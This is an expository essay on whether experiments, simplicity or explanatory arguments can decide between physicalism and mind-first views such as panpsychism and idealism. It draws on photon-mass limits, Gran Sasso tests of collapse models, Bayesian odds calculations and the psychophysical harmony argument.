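*Gauge and Higgs Bosons* (Takahashi, 2026) gives the current limit on the photon's mass as 10⁻¹⁸ electron volts, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ kilograms. At that limit, L is about 200 million kilometres, more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The force between two charged spheres ten centimetres apart would differ from Coulomb's law by only about one part in 10²⁵, so physicists have to look at much larger systems. According to the Particle Data Group's *γ Mass*, the limit comes from the behaviour of the solar wind and its magnetic field out to the orbit of Pluto. The galaxy's magnetic field would give a limit about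 a hundred million times stricter, but only if Proca's equations hold at that scale, and they may not if the photon gets its mass the way some other particles do.

Pitts (2011), in *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory*, uses this case to separate approximate from exact equivalence. An experiment could distinguish Maxwell's theory from Proca's theory with any particular mass. But every measurement has some error, so there will always be masses too small for anyone to have ruled out. The dispute is more than verbal because the theories predict different things. It is also reasonable to consider a tiny mass, since physicists long assumed, wrongly, that neutrinos had none.

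How much a tighter limit favours Maxwell depends on what someone expected beforehand. Suppose they gave even odds to zero mass and to some mass below the present limit, with every such mass equally likely. If physicists then lowered the limit tenfold without detecting a mass, the odds for zero mass would rise to 10 to 1. Suppose instead they thought each power of ten equally likely, down to 10⁻⁶⁶ grams, which Pitts cites as a rough estimate of the smallest measurable mass. That range covers about fifteen powers of ten below the present limit, so the same result would raise the odds only to 15 to 14.

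The same problem arises for the claim that wishing shifts a photon's probabilities by some tiny δ, because some values of δ will always be too small to exclude.

### Testing collapse models at the extremes

Theories that treat collapse as a real physical event agree with standard quantum theory under ordinary conditions because collapse is rare in small systems. In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber suggested that each particle collapses spontaneously about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. The collapse of a single particle is enough to put the whole object in one place, so objects with more particles collapse more often. A superposition of one of the 2,000-atom molecules in the 2019 interference experiment would last about 13,000 years, while an object with 10²³ particles would collapse about ten million times a second.

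Experimenters can therefore look for collapse by making larger superpositions. They can also monitor a lot of matter for the slight disturbances that collapse should cause in particles. *Nuclear Physics Mid Term Plan at LNGS* (2025) lists limits on collapse from clouds of cold atoms, tiny vibrating beams, gravitational-wave instruments and heat leaks in very cold equipment, as well as searches for radiation.

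A search for radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy ruled out one gravity-based model in 2026. In the 1960s the Hungarian physicist Frigyes Károlyházy argued that quantum theory and gravity together limit how precisely anyone can measure a length. By his formula, the length of a metre is uncertain by about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ metres. He concluded that space-time constantly fluctuates, and that the fluctuations make superpositions of large objects decohere. The fluctuations should also jostle charged particles, producing radiation as in Diósi's model. His original model implied far more radiation than anyone observes.

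*On the testability of the Károlyházy model* (2023) rescued the idea by dropping an auxiliary hypothesis, Károlyházy's assumption that the fluctuations travel as gravitational waves. Without it, the fluctuations' typical size in space, R_K, can take different values, and a larger R_K means less radiation. R_K had to be at least 0.11 metres to fit existing data.

But R_K couldn't be too large, or the fluctuations would not explain why nobody sees a visible object in two places, as the model is meant to do. Its supporters therefore required that a sheet of carbon atoms 10 micrometres across, about the smallest thing the eye can see, settle in one place within a hundredth of a second. This happens only if R_K is below 1.98 metres.

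Bortolotti, Piscicchia and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental exclusion of a generalized Károlyházy gravity-induced decoherence model*, tested the remaining range. They used a germanium crystal, 8 centimetres in both width and length, surrounded by copper and lead, under 1.4 kilometres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. It collected data for about 62 days between August 2014 and August 2015. They simulated the radiation expected from known sources and looked for an excess at energies of 1.3 to 1.6 million electron volts. They found no significant signal, so R_K must be above 4.64 metres (at 95 percent confidence). Even with R_K at 1.98 metres, the model implies about five and a half times as much radiation as the data allow.

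FQxI's *What kills Schrödinger's cat?* notes that the funding came from a programme on consciousness in the physical world, but consciousness isn't part of the model, and the result doesn't count for or against any mind-first view. It is useful here as an example because the theory survived one failed test by changing an assumption, yet could still be ruled out because its new parameter, R_K, had both an upper and a lower limit. Proca's theory can survive every failed test by assuming a smaller photon mass, since that mass has no lower limit above zero. Chalmers and McQueen's collapse rate λ is more like R_K, because their theory also fails if collapse is too slow. If a supporter worked out the smallest acceptable λ, experimenters could in principle rule out every remaining value.

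Two theories tested by the Gran Sasso experiment also make identical predictions for every possible measurement, as Bortolotti and colleagues explain. The wave function never collapses in Károlyházy's theory but does in the other. The data excluded both. An experiment can therefore refute the physics that two equivalent theories share without showing which would have been the better account of it.

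When an experiment rules out a prediction, it rules out only the combination of assumptions used to make it. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues make this point about the earlier Gran Sasso search in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026). That search tested Diósi's model, not Penrose's formula alone. Data from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, have since raised that model's minimum spread for each particle's mass to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eight times the earlier figure. Curceanu and colleagues add that anyone who modifies the theory to avoid a limit must specify the change exactly, so that other experiments can test it.

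### Where the mind-first views fall

The table compares mind-first views with physicalism combined with standard physics.

| Relation to physicalism with standard physics | Views | What experiments on matter could do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivalent about matter | Russellian panpsychism without extra laws; realist idealism; Kastrup's and Pearce's idealism | Refute the shared physics, but not separate the views |
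| Exactly equivalent about observations only | Anti-realist idealism, which denies that unobserved matter exists independently | The same |
| Approximately equivalent | Panpsychist versions of consciousness-collapse theory with slow collapse; Orch OR, if its flickers of experience are basic | Find the difference or narrow the range where it could be |
| Not specified enough to classify | Strømme's field; Hoffman's agents; Matloff's stars; panpsychism with unstated extra laws in brains | Little until someone supplies the missing laws and numbers |

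The third row needs a qualification. A physicalist who adopts the same collapse equation makes exactly the same predictions about matter as the panpsychist, so a successful test would move both into the first row.

Views in the last row are sometimes harder to refute than those in the first, but for the worse reason that their predictions are unclear. Goff's Russellian panpsychism predicts the same result as physics for every experiment. Nobody can say what Strømme's theory implies for a photon count, so nobody can say whether it agrees with physics.

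### Is there anything left to disagree about?

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, would have said that the views in the first row don't really disagree. They held that the factual content of a statement lies in the observations that would support or refute it. As Pitts explains, Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach therefore regarded theories with the same observable consequences as the same theory in different words, not as rivals. On this view, "charge is experience" and "charge is not experience" are two ways of talking about charge, so choosing between them is like choosing between miles and kilometres.

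Some philosophers reach a similar verdict without relying on positivism. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* defends structural realism, the view that theories describe the structure of the world, and concludes that empirically equivalent theories are "cognitively indistinguishable". Van Fraassen more cautiously allows that one of two equivalent theories may be true and the other false, but he doesn't think scientists need to believe either.

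Realists reply that something can be true even if nobody can find it out. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that nobody could tell apart, even by observing forever, because light from the relevant regions would never arrive. It seems odd to say that such a universe has no particular shape. Realists also point out that no observation could support or refute the positivists' principle, so by its own standard it has no factual content. Positivists can answer that the principle is a proposal about how to use language, but then nobody has to accept it.

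Pain is a more pressing example. Suppose a patient receives one drug that stops all movement and another that prevents any memory of the operation. If two theories agree about every physical event in the patient's body but disagree about whether the patient is in agony, no public observation will show which theory is right. Yet almost everyone would think that the patient either is or isn't in agony, and that it matters which.

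This reply works well when theories disagree about who feels what. It is weaker when a physicalist and a panpsychist agree about that too and disagree only about whether experience or physical structure is basic. They would treat the patient the same way and expect the same suffering, and neither the patient's pain nor the shape of the universe shows that their question has an answer. A realist has to argue separately that it has one, for example by saying that the answer makes a difference to what could exist. A perfect physical copy of the patient would have to feel the same pain if the physicalist is right, but if experience is basic, a copy with the same structure and a different inner nature might feel nothing.

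## Can simplicity or explanation decide between physicalism and mind-first views?

When two theories predict the same observations, people can still argue that one explains more or assumes less. Most of the case for panpsychism and idealism, and much of the case for physicalism, consists of arguments like this.

### The case for starting with mind

Goff (2023), in *Science vs. Scientism in Consciousness Research*, supposes that researchers find human consciousness wherever integrated information reaches a maximum. A physicalist would say consciousness is that integrated information. A panpsychist would say conscious particles combine when integrated information reaches the maximum, and a dualist would say a special law then produces consciousness. All three expect the same correlation, so Goff thinks no experiment could show which is right.

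He argues instead from each person's private knowledge that they are conscious. Physicists believe in many things they can't observe, such as quantum wave functions, but only to explain things they can observe. Consciousness is different because the thing that needs explaining can't be publicly observed.

Goff argues that physicalists can't explain consciousness, mainly on the basis of the zombie argument and the knowledge argument. In the best-known version of the knowledge argument, from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books. When she leaves and sees a red rose, she learns what it is like to see red. If she already knew all the physical facts, she must have learned a fact of another kind. Goff adds that panpsychists can explain matter in terms of mind.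 If Russell was right about physics, simple conscious things that interact in the patterns physicists describe are enough to make up a physical world.

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that some of the basic ingredients of matter must already have experience. No water molecule is liquid, but the way the molecules slide past each other explains why a lot of them make a liquid. Strawson thinks nothing similar could explain how wholly unfeeling particles make a feeling.

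Kastrup argues that idealism is the simpler view. He says that people know only experience directly and infer the existence of matter outside all minds. If a cosmic mind can explain everything that such matter explains, he sees no reason to believe in the matter. Chalmers recalls a saying that people start as materialists, then become dualists, then panpsychists, and finally idealists. He thinks the last step comes from seeing little reason to believe in anything beyond consciousness.

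### The case for physicalism

Physicalists point to how closely the mind depends on the brain. In 1848 an iron rod went through the brain of Phineas Gage, a railway worker. He survived, but people who knew him said he had changed from balanced and well-liked to coarse and profane. As Mørch explains, researchers have since found that tumours, surgery, drugs and magnetic pulses all change experience, which suggests that experience never changes unless the brain does. Physicalists say the best explanation is that the mind and the working brain are the same thing. The dependence is good evidence against a soul that could function without a brain, but panpsychists expect the same dependence, as Goff's example shows.

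Physicalists also appeal to the past success of physical explanations. People once explained disease by evil spirits and life by a vital force, and biologists replaced both with physical mechanisms. Chalmers thinks consciousness is a different sort of problem. Vitalists doubted that any mechanism could do what living things do, such as grow and reproduce, and biologists answered them by finding the mechanisms. A neuroscientist can explain in the same way how people tell red from green, but someone can still ask why doing so feels like anything. Past success is therefore weaker evidence about felt experience than about behaviour. It is still some evidence, because people have often been wrong about what science could never explain. Physicalists can also cite Carroll's objection that a mental ingredient explains nothing if it leaves the behaviour of matter unchanged.

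Illusionists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, deny that there is a felt quality left to explain. They accept that people have pains and see colours, in the sense that their brains register damage and sort wavelengths of light. But they think introspection misleads people into believing these states also have a private feel that no physical description could capture. On this view, scientists have to explain only why people believe in the feel, just as a psychologist explains why two equal lines look unequal without looking for a real difference in length.

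Strawson thinks this is absurd, because a pain that seems to hurt does hurt. Frankish replies that the objection treats seeming as another feeling. He thinks a pain seems to have a felt quality when the brain represents it as having one, and that a machine could represent its own states that way too.

The disagreement is about how certain we can be that felt experience exists. Illusionists say that nobody has felt experience in the sense at issue, so someone who gives illusionism a 20 percent chance of being true can be at most 80 percent certain that she has it. Most people with a toothache will be far more certain than that that they feel pain, which is a good reason to doubt illusionism. An illusionist would reply that a brain under this illusion would report exactly the same certainty.

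### What each view leaves unexplained

Physicalists who accept felt experience have to deal with the explanatory gap: we apparently can't work out from the physical facts what an experience is like, or why there is one at all. Many reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Similarly, someone who knows that Mark Twain is at a party might be surprised to hear that Samuel Clemens is there, though it is the same fact. This reply may save physicalism from refutation, but it doesn't explain why a certain brain process feels like seeing red rather than like seeing blue or like nothing.

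Panpsychists assume that experience exists from the start, but only in tiny pieces. In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, no one is conscious of the whole sentence. Panpsychists have to explain why the conscious particles in a brain form a single consciousness when the twelve men do not.

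This combination problem has several parts. It is hard to see how a large number of subjects could combine into one further subject, when each seems to have its own point of view. It is also hard to see how a few basic qualities, perhaps one each for mass, charge and spin, could produce every colour, smell and itch. Finally, it is unclear why a visual experience of a face has a simple layout when the brain underneath it contains an enormous number of particles in a very different arrangement.

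The knowledge and conceivability arguments against physicalism can also be turned against panpsychism. Even if Mary had learned in her room what it is like to be each particle in a human brain, she might still have been unable to work out what it is like to see red. And if zombies are conceivable, so is a creature whose particles are all conscious but which has no mind of its own. *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism*, a thesis from Durham University, accepts that panpsychism is open to a conceivability argument of this kind and recommends that both sides give up such arguments. It instead defends panpsychism with an argument about the evolution of consciousness. Goff uses the knowledge and conceivability arguments to choose between panpsychism and physicalism, so he has to show that they don't refute both.

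Emergent panpsychists avoid the problem by adding a law under which simple minds produce a new one in certain conditions. But dualists also have a law under which minds arise in certain conditions, so emergent panpsychism explains human consciousness no better than dualism does.

Micro-idealists face the combination problem too, since they also start with tiny minds. Cosmic idealists have to explain how one mind becomes many. Suppose Anna has a headache while Ben enjoys a meal. If both experiences belong to a cosmic mind, that mind has the headache and the enjoyment together. But Anna experiences only the headache, and the absence of anything else is part of what her afternoon is like. The cosmic mind has no experience like that.

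Kastrup answers that the cosmic mind dissociates, as some people's minds do. Human cases suggest that one organism can have separate streams of experience. But a physicalist can look for the cause of the separation in brain connections that stop working. Kastrup can't do this, because he thinks a brain is what a dissociated mind looks like from outside. He needs to explain, in purely mental terms, what divides the cosmic mind and why the divisions fall around living bodies and not stones.

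### Consciousness as evidence

We can compare the views by treating human consciousness as a piece of evidence, C:

new odds = old odds × P(C given panpsychism) / P(C given physicalism)

The old odds are what someone would give if they knew all the physical facts about human beings but set aside their knowledge that anyone has felt experience. Nobody has ever been in that position, so any figures for these odds are matters of judgement.

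A podcast episode, *An F-Inductive Argument for Panpsychism* (2020), argues, much as Roelofs does, that consciousness is certain given panpsychism and less than certain given physicalism. But panpsychism entails only that something is conscious. Particles could have experiences that never combine into a human mind, so the combination problem should bring the probability of human consciousness given panpsychism below 1.

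Suppose someone considers only these two views and starts with odds of 9 to 1 for physicalism, which gives panpsychism a probability of 10 percent. The table shows the probability of panpsychism after they take C into account.

| | C is certain given physicalism | C has a probability of 0.2 given physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| **C is certain given panpsychism** | 10% | 36% |
| **C has a probability of 0.5 given panpsychism** | 5% | 22% |

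For the top right figure, the odds for panpsychism are 1/9 × 1/0.2, or 5 to 9. The same evidence can therefore more than triple the probability of panpsychism or halve it, depending on what each view leads a person to expect.

Some physicalists think that anyone who fully understood the physical facts could work out that people are conscious, and they can use the left-hand column. Most physicalists think that brain processes necessitate consciousness but that people can discover this only by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. A chemist in 1700 could not have been sure that water was H₂O, even though it could not have been anything else. So even if brain processes do necessitate consciousness, that doesn't by itself make the probability 1.

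Defining physicalism as the view that felt experience exists and is physical would not change this result. The definition makes C certain given physicalism, but it also excludes physical worlds without experience, so the starting probability of physicalism drops from 0.9 to 0.18. Panpsychism still starts at 0.1, and its probability after the evidence is again 36 percent.

The same penalty should apply to panpsychism, because it also builds consciousness into the theory. Someone who set aside everything they knew about experience would have little reason to guess that charge was an experience and not some other unknown property. If they gave panpsychism a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the top right figure would be about 0.5 percent instead of 36. This seems to be the argument's most serious weakness. An illusionist would reject C and replace it with the fact that people believe they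 have felt experience. That fact is certain under both views if they share the same physics, so panpsychism stays at 10 percent.

Physicalists sometimes object that nobody has found consciousness outside brains. Conscience and Consciousness' *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter?* (2019) replies that this would count against panpsychism only if panpsychists expected people to observe it there. Nobody can observe an electron's experience even if it has one, so the failure to observe it is equally likely on both views, a likelihood ratio of 1. The reply is correct, but it also means that panpsychists can't get support from looking at electrons.

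### When simplicity is evidence

Goff thinks physicalism and panpsychism are equally simple. Physicalists accept one basic ingredient, physical reality, and panpsychists also accept one, consciousness, while dualists accept both. But panpsychism is this simple only if everything basic is mental. Panpsychists who doubt that distance and time could be mental need two kinds of basic property, and emergent panpsychists also need laws for how new minds arise.

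A simpler theory of mind isn't obviously more likely to be true. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) examines four reasons for preferring simpler theories in science and thinks the most promising is that a simpler theory tends to allow fewer outcomes. Suppose a lamp and a computer shut off at the same moment. A power cut, the simpler explanation, would make them fail together. If the bulb burned out and the computer crashed independently during the same hour, the chance that they did so within a second of each other is about 1 in 1,800, so the power cut is a much better explanation.

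If someone instead leaves the light and the computer on, goes away for six months and returns to find both off, two separate failures are more likely than a single power cut. The power cut is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to be in progress just as the person returned, whereas the bulb and the computer could have failed at any time in those six months. Huemer concludes that simplicity is evidence when the simpler theory allows fewer results and one of those results occurs.

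He doesn't think this favours physicalism over dualism. If pain had accompanied a different brain process, the dualist would have proposed a different law and the physicalist a different identity. Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, replies that physicalism made predictions that could have failed, because pain might not have accompanied any brain process at all, and brain events might have lacked physical causes. Neither possibility seems to be true, which is evidence for physicalism over dualism in general. But Bradley lists panpsychism among the views that also imply causal closure, so his reply gives physicalists no advantage over panpsychists who accept the same physics.

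Bradley also defends an argument based on the number of possible theories. If there are five possible kinds of basic substance, there are five theories with one substance and ten with two. If each group has a probability of 1/2, each one-substance theory gets 1/10 and each two-substance theory gets 1/20. This favors physicalism over dualism, but not over idealism, which is also a one-substance theory. Huemer doubts even the comparison with dualism, because he thinks the real question is how mind and matter are related, not how many substances there are.

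Huemer credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with the point that reducing one thing to another is not a real use of Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more things than necessary. Someone who says pain is a brain process still believes in pain. According to *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sober offers two justifications for the razor, neither of which assumes that simpler theories are more probable. The philosopher Marc Lange reports that Sober found many arguments from simplicity in philosophy that fall short of the justified ones in science, and few that match them.

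In a talk, Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and the Mind-Body Problem*, considered whether a statistical rule called the Akaike information criterion could help. The rule estimates how well a model will predict new data. In one form, the score is

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose pain accompanied brain state X in 100 cases out of 100. For an identity theorist, the probability of pain given X has to be 1. A dualist can leave the probability open and estimate it from the data, which also gives 1. Both theories fit the data perfectly, but the dualist's has an adjustable number, so it scores one point less. A Russellian panpsychist who thinks that pain is what realises X has no adjustable number either, and so ties with the identity theorist.

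McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, doubts that philosophers can borrow this kind of reasoning from science. A wiggly curve can pass through ten measurements exactly, but it follows their random errors and so predicts the eleventh badly. A simpler curve does better because it ignores the errors. Philosophers' data include intuitions, such as that zombies are possible, and McIntyre thinks that unreliable intuitions are usually biased rather than noisy. If the zombie intuition is wrong, it probably misleads most people in the same direction, like a ruler with its first centimetre missing. A preference for simple theories would not correct this shared error.

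Counting the kinds of stuff in a theory can also miss other complexity. Some anti-realist idealists hold that a table is just a pattern of possible experiences. The table looks one way from the door and another from the window, and it will look much the same tomorrow. Chalmers objects that these idealists have to treat every such fact as basic, whereas others can explain them all with a single table. Their theory has one kind of ingredient but an enormous number of unexplained facts. Realist idealists can also use the table to explain these facts, and so can someone who believes, as Berkeley did, that a divine mind coordinates everybody's experiences.

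Simplicity therefore gives some support to views with one kind of ingredient over dualism, and counts against the kind of idealism Chalmers criticises. None of these arguments favours physicalism over a panpsychism or realist idealism that also has one kind of ingredient and the same physical laws.

### Why feelings fit behaviour

Pain feels bad and people try to avoid what causes it, while pleasure feels good and people seek it. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, the philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue that this match is remarkably lucky on most views of consciousness. Suppose that felt pain is distinct from the brain state that makes a person pull a hand out of a fire. The laws connecting mind and brain could then have paired that brain state with pleasure, or with the experience of a buzzing sound. People would still have pulled their hands away, even if the burn felt pleasant.

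Natural selection explains why animals have a brain state that makes them avoid fire, but not why that state feels bad, because selection acts on animals and not on the laws connecting brains with feelings.

Cutter and Crummett find a similar match between feelings and words. They compare it with a machine that prints "HIGH" just after a high note and "LOUD" just after a loud one. A common cause inside the machine could explain why certain sounds always go with certain words, but not why the words describe the sounds correctly. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid also asks why the laws linking experience to physical states apply to anything in the universe, since they could have covered only physical states that never occur.

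Cutter and Crummett use the match as evidence for God, because God would have a reason to arrange it. If the match is 50 times as probable given theism as given atheism, someone who began at 10 to 1 for atheism should end at 5 to 1 for theism. They allow that it would equally support other views on which the universe tends towards value. Those would include a cosmic idealism on which the cosmic mind cares how people feel, but not Kastrup's dissociation alone, which doesn't predict what a burn would feel like.

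A functionalist can reply that pain simply is the state that makes creatures avoid damage, so it could not have been paired with any other behavior. Cutter and Crummett answer that functionalism in general is only the claim that pain is some functional state, and before anyone investigated, that state might have turned out to be one that causes approach instead of avoidance. The reply works only for functionalists who think a person could rule this out just by understanding what pain is. Naturalism Next's *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) lists this kind of functionalism among several views that avoid the puzzle, along with eliminative materialism, which denies that the mental states in question exist. Both views are hard to accept, since most people can easily imagine pain without avoidance and struggle to believe that there is no pain.

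Someone could also say that pain is bad only because people dislike or avoid it. But if the dislike is itself a feeling, we still have to explain why that feeling goes with avoidance. If the dislike is only behaviour, then a mind without a body could have exactly the experience of a torture victim without anything bad happening to it, which Cutter and Crummett find incredible.

Russellian panpsychists don't escape the puzzle just by saying that experience is the inner nature of matter. Adam Pautz points out that the same physical structure could have had different inner natures, or quiddities, which would have given people different experiences, so these panpsychists have to explain why people have the ones that fit. A panpsychist might answer that most minds belong to particles, whose experiences don't fit anything, and that a few good matches are less surprising among so many minds, just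 as one person's lottery win is less surprising if millions of people bought tickets. But nearly all human pains, pleasures and perceptions fit, and apparently so do those of other animals, so the matches are concentrated in one group, as if every member of one family had won the lottery.

Mørch has a better answer for panpsychists. She thinks that pain, by its nature, makes whoever feels it try to escape it. If so, no law could have paired pain with a desire for more pain. Cutter and Crummett reply that this connects pain only with trying, which is also mental, and that trying might still have moved the limbs the wrong way. A panpsychist can then appeal to natural selection again, because animals whose efforts to escape a fire carried them into it would have left no descendants. But this works only if a whole animal's efforts arise from what the particles in its brain feel and do, and panpsychists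 can't yet explain how even one human feeling arises that way.
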